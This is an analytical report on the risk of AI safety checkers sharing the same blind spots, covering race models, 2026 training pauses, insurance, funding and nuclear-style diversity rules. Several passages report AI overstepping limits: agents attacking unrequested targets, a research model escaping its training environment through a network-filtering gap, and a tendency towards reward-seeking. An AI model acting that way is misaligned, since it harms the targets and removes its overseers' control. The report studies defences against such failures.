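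An organisation can join both programmes, as Microsoft has. Palo Alto Networks has used models from both companies to search its own products. Large organisations can therefore get a second strong model fairly easily. Small ones are more likely to depend on whichever model their security supplier has chosen.

### One operating system and one faulty update

The argument over monoculture in computer security is much older than these models. In September 2003, weeks after the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows, Dan Geer and six other security specialists published *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*. They argued that because most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating system, one flaw could bring down a large share of them at once. They also argued that Microsoft tied its products together, which made it hard for customers to leave and made the software more complex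 and therefore less secure. The publisher was a trade association whose members included Microsoft's rivals, which gave critics a reason to question its motives.

In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider argued that the usual warning about monocultures was too simple, because attackers can also exploit badly configured machines, and staff can configure one familiar system more reliably than several. They favoured a monoculture combined with automated diversity, in which a computer makes each copy of a program slightly different. For example, an operating system can load a program into different parts of memory on each machine, so an attack that relies on fixed locations will not work on all of them.

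AI models so far have no equally easy way to create diversity, since fine-tuning again with a new random seed barely changes which requests a model fails on. Birman and Schneider's point about configuration applies better to AI models, since a team may be safer running one model well than running three badly.

The outage of 19 July 2024 showed that a defensive product can be a shared point of failure. A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers that used the company's security software. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) puts the number of disabled devices at about 8.5 million. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines, hospitals and banks relied on many of them. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

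The outage involved neither an attacker nor an AI model's judgement. It is a precedent for what happens when many organisations depend on one supplier, but it doesn't show whether different models miss the same attacks. It also shows that how different products are arranged matters. Suppose that two security products each have a 1% chance per year of disabling every machine they run on, and that their failures are unrelated.

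| Arrangement | Chance of losing half the machines | Chance of losing all of them |
|---|---|---|
| One product on every machine | 0 | 1% |
| Each product on half the machines | 2% | 0.01% |
| Both products on every machine | 0 | 2% |

Running both products on every machine may catch more attacks, but it doubles the risk of a complete outage. Splitting the machines between the two products makes a complete outage very unlikely, but partial outages become more frequent and each machine has only one checker. The same choice arises with AI filters if a filter that stops working also stops the service it protects.

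### Separate suppliers with the same weakness

Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen cite the 2024 outage in *The AI Resilience Challenge*, a report they published on 23 November 2026. It distinguishes two ways AI failures could spread between organisations. Concentration means that many organisations depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. Correlation means that separate systems fail in similar ways because they share things like data, architecture or decision logic, even if every supplier's service is working normally.

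A defender who adds suppliers can reduce concentration without much reducing correlation. The CrowdStrike update's failure was obvious within minutes, but if two companies' filters both pass the same harmful request, neither raises an alarm and both appear to be working. Cueto reports that, according to Zurich, a pattern of failures could emerge through claims, complaints, regulatory action or lawsuits at separate organisations.

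The report sorts risks into four zones according to how well people understand them and how widely the losses could spread. A faulty update belongs with the risks that have an identifiable cause but can affect many companies at once. A blind spot shared by several models would be harder to place before it caused damage, because nobody would know its cause or extent.

The report relies on expert opinion from interviews with 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists, conducted between July and September 2026. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study did not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. Most of the interviewees worked for an insurer, which has good reason to look for losses that could occur together. The studies of model errors, which measure shared mistakes, are much stronger evidence of them.

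*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction in finance, listing market concentration and model uniformity separately among five features of AI that could amplify a financial crisis. Excessive trust is another, and it could make convergence harder to notice. The longer a popular model works well, the less reason its users see to pay for a second one, and without a second model they have fewer chances to discover what the first misses.

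Zurich recommends that organisations trace their use of AI beyond their direct suppliers and test whether they can switch to an alternative during a disruption. A defender following this advice would ask each security company which model its product runs on and whether it changes models without notice. Two suppliers that used different models at the time of purchase may later move to the same stronger model, leaving the defender dependent on it for both products.

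## Does keeping many frontier developers in business make a race or proliferation worse?

Keeping many frontier developers in business probably does make a race or proliferation worse if each developer sets its own pace. In most formal models of an AI race, adding developers raises the risk of disaster, though the size of the increase depends on assumptions that nobody can yet test. A rule that binds every developer could matter much more than the number of developers.

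A defender who wants frontier models with separate lineages currently relies on several companies being able to train them. Each company may cut safety work to keep up with its competitors, and a dangerous model could escape from any of them. If each developer independently had a 2% chance per year of losing control of such a model, the yearly chance that at least one would do so would be about 6% with three developers and 18% with ten. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) says that developers who spend less on safety may improve their models faster, which could leave the least careful developers with the most powerful systems.

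A new competitor doesn't always bring a new lineage, either. One that distils a rival's model joins the race but adds little diversity.

### How the number of teams affects the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

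Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams and ranges from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* · *e* more to it than losing. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

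s = µ / (e · n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With µ and *e* both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Each of the five is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory more dangerous.

The table uses the paper's formulas with enmity set to 0.5. Cutting corners can make up for a large gap in skill when µ is 1, but skill matters much more when µ is 5.

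| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams reduce the risk in one case, when skill matters and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. When everyone's capability is public, the winner is safer the larger its lead over the second team, and that lead tends to be smaller with more teams.

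Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's, and that encouraging teams to merge would usually help. Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk in every case. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model to study a promise by developers to share exceptional profits, which would make it matter less who wins the race.

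The public case gives some support to defenders who want more variety, because a developer too far behind to threaten the leader doesn't shorten the lead and so adds no risk. But people may behave less calmly than this reasoning assumes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. Fear of falling behind and the opponent's behaviour, and not just a taste for risk, helped explain the unsafe choices. Each race had only two players, so the experiment did not test the effect of adding more.

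### Later models

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and cannot respond to each other over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a longer race, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, but finishing early improves the odds of winning a commercial prize.

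| Developers | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Any number, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A developer accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least

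N · r + κ · (N − 1) · π

Here *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three developers, *r* at 0.0025, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the threshold is 0.0825. Under a common rule, the threshold is only *r*, or 0.0025, because no developer gets ahead and the industry counts all of the danger.

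The percentages are illustrative. Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and chose κ so that three developers would spend half their computing power on research. If the starting risk is 25% instead, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%. The table also assumes that adding developers doesn't by itself add danger. When Gan gave each developer its own fixed hazard, more developers did not always mean a harder race, but total risk still rose from one developer to five in every case.

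Each extra developer adds less to a defence than the one before. At the error correlation Kohli found, going from two developers to five adds only about half an independent vote.

In Gan's model, the race could also be stopped without closing any company. If every developer published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. But sharing methods could make their models more alike, and the findings would also reach foreign rivals. Some variety would remain, since Chang and colleagues found that separate pretraining runs produce models with different weaknesses even when the data is the same.

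Other models give reason to doubt that ignorance about rivals is safest. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high enough risk want to stop if their rivals do, but they end up in a war of attrition if they cannot see clearly whether the others have stopped. Knowing that a rival has stopped therefore makes it easier to end a race, even though knowing a rival's capability can encourage a close one.

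Competition can also reward caution if customers or regulators notice carelessness. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two developers that share a market in proportion to their speed, except that a careful developer takes the whole market if the other is caught being careless. If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, its expected share against a careful rival is 60% times the chance of escaping detection, compared with 50% if it is careful too. Leaving aside the cost of precautions, cutting corners is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below one in six.

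### The case against restricting AI to a few developers

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. It predicts that people can remain in control of AI, and that AI will change society over decades because organisations adopt new technology slowly. For catastrophic risk, it recommends resilience, meaning preparing society to withstand and recover from harm from any source.

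Narayanan and Kapoor argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands makes society more fragile. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, so restrictions would need severe enforcement, and a single leak could undo them. Having fewer suppliers would deepen the monoculture. They also doubt that competition always undermines safety. In self-driving cars, for example, companies with poor safety records have tended to lose out.

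This argument is strong for flaws in products people already use, but weaker for accidents during development, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect risk to come mainly from deployment. In 2026, OpenAI twice interrupted training after incidents involving models it had not released. Defences outside the company can limit the damage if such a model escapes, but they do not make developers more careful beforehand.

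### One joint project

The opposite approach is a single project. With one developer, Gan's threshold falls to the same level as under a common rule, because the developer has no rival to beat. Governments would have one site to guard and one organisation to inspect, and the project could delay a model without losing customers to a rival.

But if the project trained only one lineage, every defence built on its models could share the same blind spot. A thief would need to break into only one organisation to get the best model. Whoever ran the project would also decide who could use the strongest defences and on what terms. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a 2024 essay by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, argues, on balance, against centralising development, mainly because it would concentrate power.

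A national project would also leave foreign competitors in the race. Suppose five companies with an enmity of 0.5 become two national projects with an enmity of 1. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if µ is 1 and everyone's capability is public, the risk stays at about 67% because the greater hostility cancels the benefit of having fewer teams.

Bringing everyone into one project would be even harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 programmes in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes could compete at today's frontier, but an agreement among the leaders would still need a way to deal with others that caught up.

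### Pauses and talks in late 2026

OpenAI paused some frontier training in August 2026, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites an incident involving Hugging Face, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. It also cites early evidence that OpenAI's coming model Astra might reach the company's critical threshold for cyber capability.

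On 20 September, a research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filtering, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until 1 October.

These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a short time without waiting for its rivals. They are weak evidence that it could stop for months, and both followed incidents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that similar but less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. That supports the worry that each additional frontier developer is another possible source of an escape.

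In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of its position.

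Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's own loss figures and described the drawbacks of using loss as a measure. Loss does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning.

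Common limits would let several developers stay in business, but this limit could also give their models a shared weakness. The experiments on o3 suggest that reinforcement learning favours reward-seeking, so if companies all relied on it more heavily, their models might all become more reward-seeking.

Anthropic has also slowed some of its own work. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In Gan's model, if one of three developers slows to the pace set by the common rule, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This drop is only 27% as large as the one when all three slow down.

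Some critics object to letting the leading developers set the pace of AI development. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse". If today's leaders wrote the rules, they could make it harder for new developers to enter, and defenders would have fewer lineages to choose from.

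Governments have so far agreed on less than the companies propose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. After Donald Trump met China's president in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

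On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Neither the talks nor the proposed compact, as described so far, would limit the number of developers or their speed. Both are based on the assumption that several countries will go on building advanced AI. Incident reports could still help defenders discover which failures different companies' models share.

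### Getting diversity without adding to the race

Defenders can look for variety among models below the frontier. A small, separately pretrained checker doesn't compete for the prize in Gan's model, and weaker models can catch some cases that stronger ones miss. Its developer would have to keep it small, however, and small models will become more capable each year. Publishing its weights would also let attackers study it and remove its safeguards.

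A frontier developer could instead train several model lineages itself, and new pretraining runs could provide much of the available diversity. On the HELM leaderboard, models from different companies shared nearly as many wrong answers as models from the same company. Training a checker with a tenth of the main model's parameters on the same amount of text would take roughly a tenth of the computing power.

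But two models built by one company may share the same graders and security, and be affected by the same management mistakes. A separate team with its own graders would help, as would outside testers. Customers would still depend on that one company to keep both models running.

Shared rules would keep independent companies in business while reducing their reason to race. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September, requires internal controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan finds that even if every developer used 25% of its computing power for safety research instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe in a three-way race would fall only from 75% to about 54%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds little evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

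A binding limit on the speed of AI development would need inspectors who could tell what each company's computers were doing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every computing job and let auditors check what share of computing goes to improving capabilities. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%. They think the basic method would be too easy to cheat, but that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%.

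A rule that limits each company's capability research could discourage diversity by accident. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer to count too much work as capability research rather than too little, so that companies cannot evade limits by relabelling it. Pretraining a second model lineage for defence might then use up part of a company's allowance. Regulators could exempt checkers below a fixed size, as long as the company did not use them to build its next frontier model. They could also set a safety standard for every company but let each choose its own training and testing methods, so that a flaw in one method would not affect them all.

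## Who would pay for diversity, or require it?

No major funder or regulator appears to pay for or require AI models that fail on different cases. Public programmes pay for more defence, and financial regulators ask firms to use suppliers they can replace. The closest precedent for a mandate is in nuclear power, where US regulators have spent decades trying to stop one software fault from disabling several safety systems.

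### Why buyers underpay

In the earlier example, 100 organisations share a model with a 1% yearly risk of an attack that hits them all. Suppose each victim loses $1 million, plus $10,000 for every other victim, because they compete for the same repair specialists. Each organisation then loses $1.99 million in an attack, or an average of $19,900 a year. If one organisation moves to a model with unrelated weaknesses and a 1.2% yearly risk, its average loss falls to $12,000 a year, a saving of $7,900. The other 99 save an average of $100 each, or $9,900 in total, because they have one fewer competitor for repairs.

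The organisation's move away from the popular model is worth $17,800 a year to the whole group. But if moving costs the organisation $12,000 a year in fees and staff time, it will stay where it is. A subsidy of just over $4,100 would persuade it to move. The others would gain by paying the subsidy, but each would prefer that someone else paid.

Buyers pay for protection against outages, price rises and the loss of a supplier because they suffer those losses themselves. In November 2026, the trade association techUK published a paper on supplier choice in AI and cloud computing for British financial firms, according to Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026). A bank with a second model on standby can switch when the first one goes down. But the standby doesn't help when the first model misses an attack, because it is idle and nobody knows to switch. Running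 the standby on 5% of cases would give the bank some evidence of what its main model misses, for about 5% of what it would cost to run the standby on every case.

### Programmes that pay for more defence

Several programmes already spend large sums on AI safety or cyber defence. The table shows what recipients must do or provide.

| Payer | Programme | Sum | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| US research agencies | AI Cyber Challenge | $29.5 million in prizes | Systems that find and repair flaws, released as open source |
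| UK research agency ARIA | Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Mathematical methods for checking AI systems |
| UK government | Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer | £225 million | Research proposals |
| Swiss public institutions | The initiative behind Apertus, an open language model | About 20 million francs, plus computing time | Open models and research |
| UK AI Security Institute and partners | Alignment Project | £15 million at its launch in 2025 | Research on keeping AI systems under control |
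| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | 2025 call for technical safety research | About $40 million | Work on listed problems, such as jailbreaks |
| Anthropic | Project Glasswing | $100 million in credits | Defensive work with Anthropic's model |
| OpenAI | Trusted Access for Cyber | $10 million in credits | Defensive work with OpenAI's models |

None of these requires models to differ as a condition of payment. Apertus comes closest to providing that difference. Its developers pretrained it from scratch and documented its data, so a defender can check its lineage far more easily than a commercial model's. But its backers wanted an open model that did not depend on foreign companies, and they did not choose its design to catch attacks that other models miss. ARIA's programme could also add variety, since a mathematical proof works very differently from a check by a second language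 model.

Public supercomputers could supply more lineages cheaply if the checkers were small. Chang and colleagues cite a figure of about 15,000 processor-hours to pretrain a seven-billion-parameter model. Isambard-AI has 5,448 processors, so the whole machine could finish one such run in about three hours. Data preparation, safety training and years of upkeep would probably cost more than the computing.

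A prize could reward difference directly if its scoring were designed carefully. DARPA's contest gave a team the same points for a flaw whether or not its rivals had found it. Splitting the reward among everyone who finds a flaw could still favour a copy over a different system. Suppose an existing system finds 40 flaws, each worth $10,000. A copy that finds the same 40 would earn half of each reward, or $200,000. A different system that finds 15 flaws, 10 of them new, would earn only $125,000. If the organisers paid newcomers only for flaws the existing system had missed, the copy would earn nothing and the different system would earn $100,000.

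Credits from AI companies work against diversity, because each company offers them for its own model. A government or foundation could offer credits for any supplier other than the defender's main one.

### Insurers and simultaneous claims

An insurer that covers many organisations has to pay when many of them suffer losses at once, a risk that each organisation ignores. Parametrix, a company that models technology outages, estimated that the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 cost the largest US companies $5.4 billion, and that cyber insurance would cover 10% to 20% of this.

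Suppose an insurer covers 100 organisations for $1 million each. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. If every customer uses the same model, and it has a 1% chance of failing each year, the insurer needs $100 million. If 25 customers use each of four unrelated models, and each model has a 1.2% chance of failing, two or more will fail in the same year less than once in 1,000 years, so $25 million is enough.

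| | One model | Four models |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Yearly cost of holding capital, at 5% | $5 million | $1.25 million |
| Total | $6 million | $2.45 million |

The insurer could therefore offer customers discounts of up to $35,500 each per year to spread themselves across the four models. An actual insurer would save less, because its capital also backs unrelated risks such as fires. It would save nothing if the four models shared a weakness.

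So far, insurers have more often limited their exposure than paid to reduce it. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. Some insurers do sell AI cover. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began offering policies that pay out when an AI tool performs worse than expected. These policies require comparing a model with its own earlier performance, which does not show whether it fails when other customers' models do.

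### What nuclear regulators require

A reactor's protection system usually has several channels, so if a part breaks in one, the others can still shut the reactor down. When plants began replacing older electronics with computers, a single software error could disable every channel at once. This is a common-mode failure, which the nuclear industry calls a common-cause failure.

In 1993, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, adopted a policy on such failures. Owners had to check how the plant would respond to every accident in its safety analysis if the software failed everywhere. If the software failure could disable a safety function, they had to provide a different way to perform that function or to keep the plant safe. They also had to install separate manual controls in the control room.

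The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) guides the staff who review applications under the current version of the policy. A review follows roughly these steps:

1. The owner ranks the computer system by its importance to safety. A system that shuts down the reactor needs a detailed assessment, while a chiller that cools the control room needs a less rigorous one.
2. The owner tries to rule out a common-mode failure. One way is to build the system from different parts that can each do the job alone. The parts must not share power supplies, memory or maintenance tools whose failure could disable the safety function. Another way is to test every possible combination and sequence of inputs.
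3. If the owner cannot rule out the failure, it can show that other equipment or an operator would act in time, that the consequences would be acceptable, or that the added risk would be small.
4. If the risk is significant and no other measure is adequate, the owner must add a different system or procedure.
5. The owner provides independent manual controls, or shows that another arrangement is as safe.

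The second step shows how much harder the problem is for AI. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible inputs of only ten tokens, so nobody could test them all.

Preckshot's 1994 report for the NRC, *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, lists six kinds of diversity. The last column of this table adds the nearest AI equivalents.

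| Kind | In a nuclear plant | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Different people design or maintain each system | Separate development teams |
| Design | Different approaches to the same problem | A language model and a set of decision trees |
| Software | Separate groups write programs for the same purpose | Separately pretrained models |
| Functional | Systems with different physical jobs that both help in an accident | A content filter and a limit on what an agent can access |
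| Signal | Different measurements, such as neutron levels and pressure | One checker reads a model's output and another its internal activity |
| Equipment | Different hardware | Different processors and supporting software |

Preckshot warns that using different manufacturers does not guarantee diversity, because two suppliers may relabel the same circuit board. The same applies to companies that build filters on the same open-weight model. Preckshot also cites Knight and Leveson's experiment as evidence, though "very sparse", that separate programmers too often make similar mistakes.

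In 2010, the NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* addressed how much diversity is enough and grouped acceptable designs into three strategies. The most diverse strategy combines different technologies, such as analogue and digital equipment. The middle one combines distinct approaches within one technology, such as an ordinary processor and a chip with its logic wired in. The least diverse combines variations of one approach, such as two makes of processor. By analogy, two transformers from different companies would probably belong in the least diverse group, and a language model paired with a conventional fuzzer would be much closer to the most diverse.

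Even the nuclear industry has no accepted way to measure diversity. The 2010 report includes a scoring method, but the NRC warns reviewers that the method "has not been benchmarked" and cannot justify a design by itself. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, says countries have not agreed on how much diversity is adequate for backup systems. In the 1990s, a US expert committee supported the NRC's basic position but asked it to keep revisiting how it judges whether diversity is adequate (Nuclear News, 2021).

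Without clear criteria, owners chose what was easiest to justify. Their analyses typically concluded that human diversity carried the least regulatory uncertainty, according to the NRC's 2010 report. An AI rule that asked only for "diverse models" could have a similar result, with buyers choosing models from two companies and doing nothing more.

### What compliance costs, and why the policy changed

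Idaho National Laboratory (2024) reports that one US utility's safety-system upgrade in the 2000s took more than ten years and cost over $200 million, nearly 10% of the reactor unit's original construction cost. The project discouraged other owners for two decades. *Digital Safety-Related Instrumentation and Control (I&C) System Modernizations*, a report from the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, estimates that a first-of-a-kind digital protection system for a two-unit plant would cost more than $80 million. Both figures cover whole projects, and neither source gives the cost of diversity separately.

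Owners objected to the assumption behind the rules as well as the expense. In Reuters Events' *US operator urges faster changes to I&C rules holding back digitization*, a plant operator's representative complains that reviewers assume a common-mode software failure will occur unless the owner can show diversity or a sufficiently simple design.

The nuclear industry's fullest case against diversity is Campbell's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations* (2022), written for the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association. Campbell argues that diverse systems add equipment, engineering and maintenance, and that their complexity has contributed to aircraft accidents. If both systems follow the same mistaken requirement, testing will confirm that both are "correct". Ghanem raises the same problem for AI checkers that share a specification.

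Campbell also argues that the policy delays better technology. One utility reported that digital upgrades to feedwater and turbine controls had cut related emergency shutdowns by 74% to 95%. Those were not safety systems, so a protection system might not improve as much. With AI, a slow approval process could similarly leave defenders with an old pair of models when one new model would catch more.

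The NRC's staff partly agreed. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022) asked the Commission to let owners use measures other than diversity, because digital design and methods of estimating risk had matured. The NRC's independent safety advisers, the ACRS, called this reasonable. The staff wanted to keep the requirement for separate manual controls, but the Commission edited the policy to allow another approach if the plant is comparably safe (NRC, *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*). The Commission approved the revision in May 2023.

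Dorman writes that when the policy was revised, experience was still too limited to estimate the probability of common-mode failures with confidence. For the most important systems, the staff would therefore not accept a numerical claim that good design had made such a failure unlikely. Owners could instead assume a pessimistic probability and calculate how much the failure would add to the plant's overall risk.

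### Which conditions carry over to AI

An AI regulator could use the same approach without first measuring independence. It could tell the operator of an AI agent to assume that every model watching the agent misses the same dangerous action, then ask what would limit the damage. That might be a spending limit, a restricted account or a person who has to approve the action. The rule against shared tools would also be easy to apply to AI, for example to scanners and software libraries.

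Nuclear power and AI are very different in other ways. The United States has about 100 power reactors, and the NRC can refuse to license a change before it takes effect. AI models run in millions of places, often without a licence, and their developers may replace them several times a year. A reactor has a small number of critical safety functions and a fairly clear safe state, whereas a filter has to judge an endless variety of text and would make the service useless if it blocked everything. Nuclear reviewers mainly consider hidden design faults that ordinary plant conditions might trigger, while attackers deliberately search for such faults in AI systems.

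A diversity mandate would fit best where an AI system can cause severe harm and a simpler safeguard can stop it, as in a power grid or a payment system. It would be much harder to justify for every chatbot filter.

### Rules on dependence in 2025 and 2026

Financial regulators have been the most explicit about the problem. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national authorities, proposed 12 practices for financial firms. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that common models, data or infrastructure could make firms behave alike and worsen market stress. The remedies mostly concern suppliers. Under the proposals, firms should record which AI providers they rely on, and their exit plans for important uses may include switching to another provider or returning to manual work.

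Neither remedy requires a replacement that makes different mistakes. In one FSB example that comes close to diversity, a lender runs a new machine-learning model alongside its older non-AI model and compares the results. But the lender does this to check a model it cannot fully explain, and the practices are voluntary. The GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, supports the practices but does not want supervisors to turn them into prescriptive requirements.

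Supervisors also lack the information to enforce much more. In October 2025, the FSB reported that limited data and transparency made supplier dependence and market correlation particularly hard to monitor. European Central Bank research published in November 2026 found that firms using the same AI technology can share risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The researchers called for better data and stronger oversight of critical providers.

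The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to consider whether a contract would leave them dependent on a technology provider they could not easily replace. In November 2025, EU authorities named 19 critical providers for direct oversight. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The EU's AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use backups to make those systems more robust, but does not require a backup to differ from the original.

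Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that US banking supervisors have asked banks whether they use AI agents in cyber defence and whether they use Chinese technology. If such questions lead banks to drop Chinese models, the banks will lose some of the best open-weight alternatives to American ones. Federal banking agencies, however, left AI agents out of their formal guidance this year, while state attorneys general urged Congress to do the opposite, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

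Government purchasing rules also focus on the ability to switch vendors. A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, M-25-22, directs US agencies to avoid dependence on a single AI vendor, for instance by including contract terms that let them move their data and models. An agency could meet such terms and still use one model for everything.

Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law does not require the models to be independent of one another, and because the duty falls on developers, it does not oblige a defender to use a second model. Auditing each developer separately would not show whether their models miss the same attacks, but an auditor with several developers as clients could check this if all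 of those developers agreed.

### Comparing the options

| Option | Main cost | Who could enforce it | Could they measure independence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize for catches that existing systems miss | Prize money and new test cases | The organiser | Yes, on the contest's cases |
| Public funding for separate pretraining | Computing, staff and upkeep | The funder, through grant terms | It could verify separate training, but would need tests to compare failures |
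| Credits for a second supplier | Model use and setting up the second system | The funder | Only if recipients shared their results |
| Insurance discounts | Lower premiums | Insurers, through policy terms | Slowly, from claims |
| Exit plans and supplier records | Administration and standby contracts | Financial supervisors | No, these show only whether a firm can switch |
| Mandatory different safeguard | A second system, testing and delay | A regulator that can stop unsafe use | Only with common tests, though it could assume joint failure |

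Prizes are the easiest to start with, because the organiser controls both the money and the cases. A mandate has the strongest enforcement but could impose large costs before anyone knows which pairs of models work well together.

A public testing body could help with most of these options by running many models on the same private set of harmful cases and publishing how often each pair of models misses the same case. A set of 1,000 cases may be enough if the first model misses 10% of them, because the body can then try the second model on about 100 misses. If the second catches 44 of those, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish it from a copy of the first model that catches 18%. If the first model misses only 1%, the body needs about 10,000 cases for the same precision. It would also have to keep replacing the cases, because attackers change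 their methods and developers could train their models on any cases that leaked.
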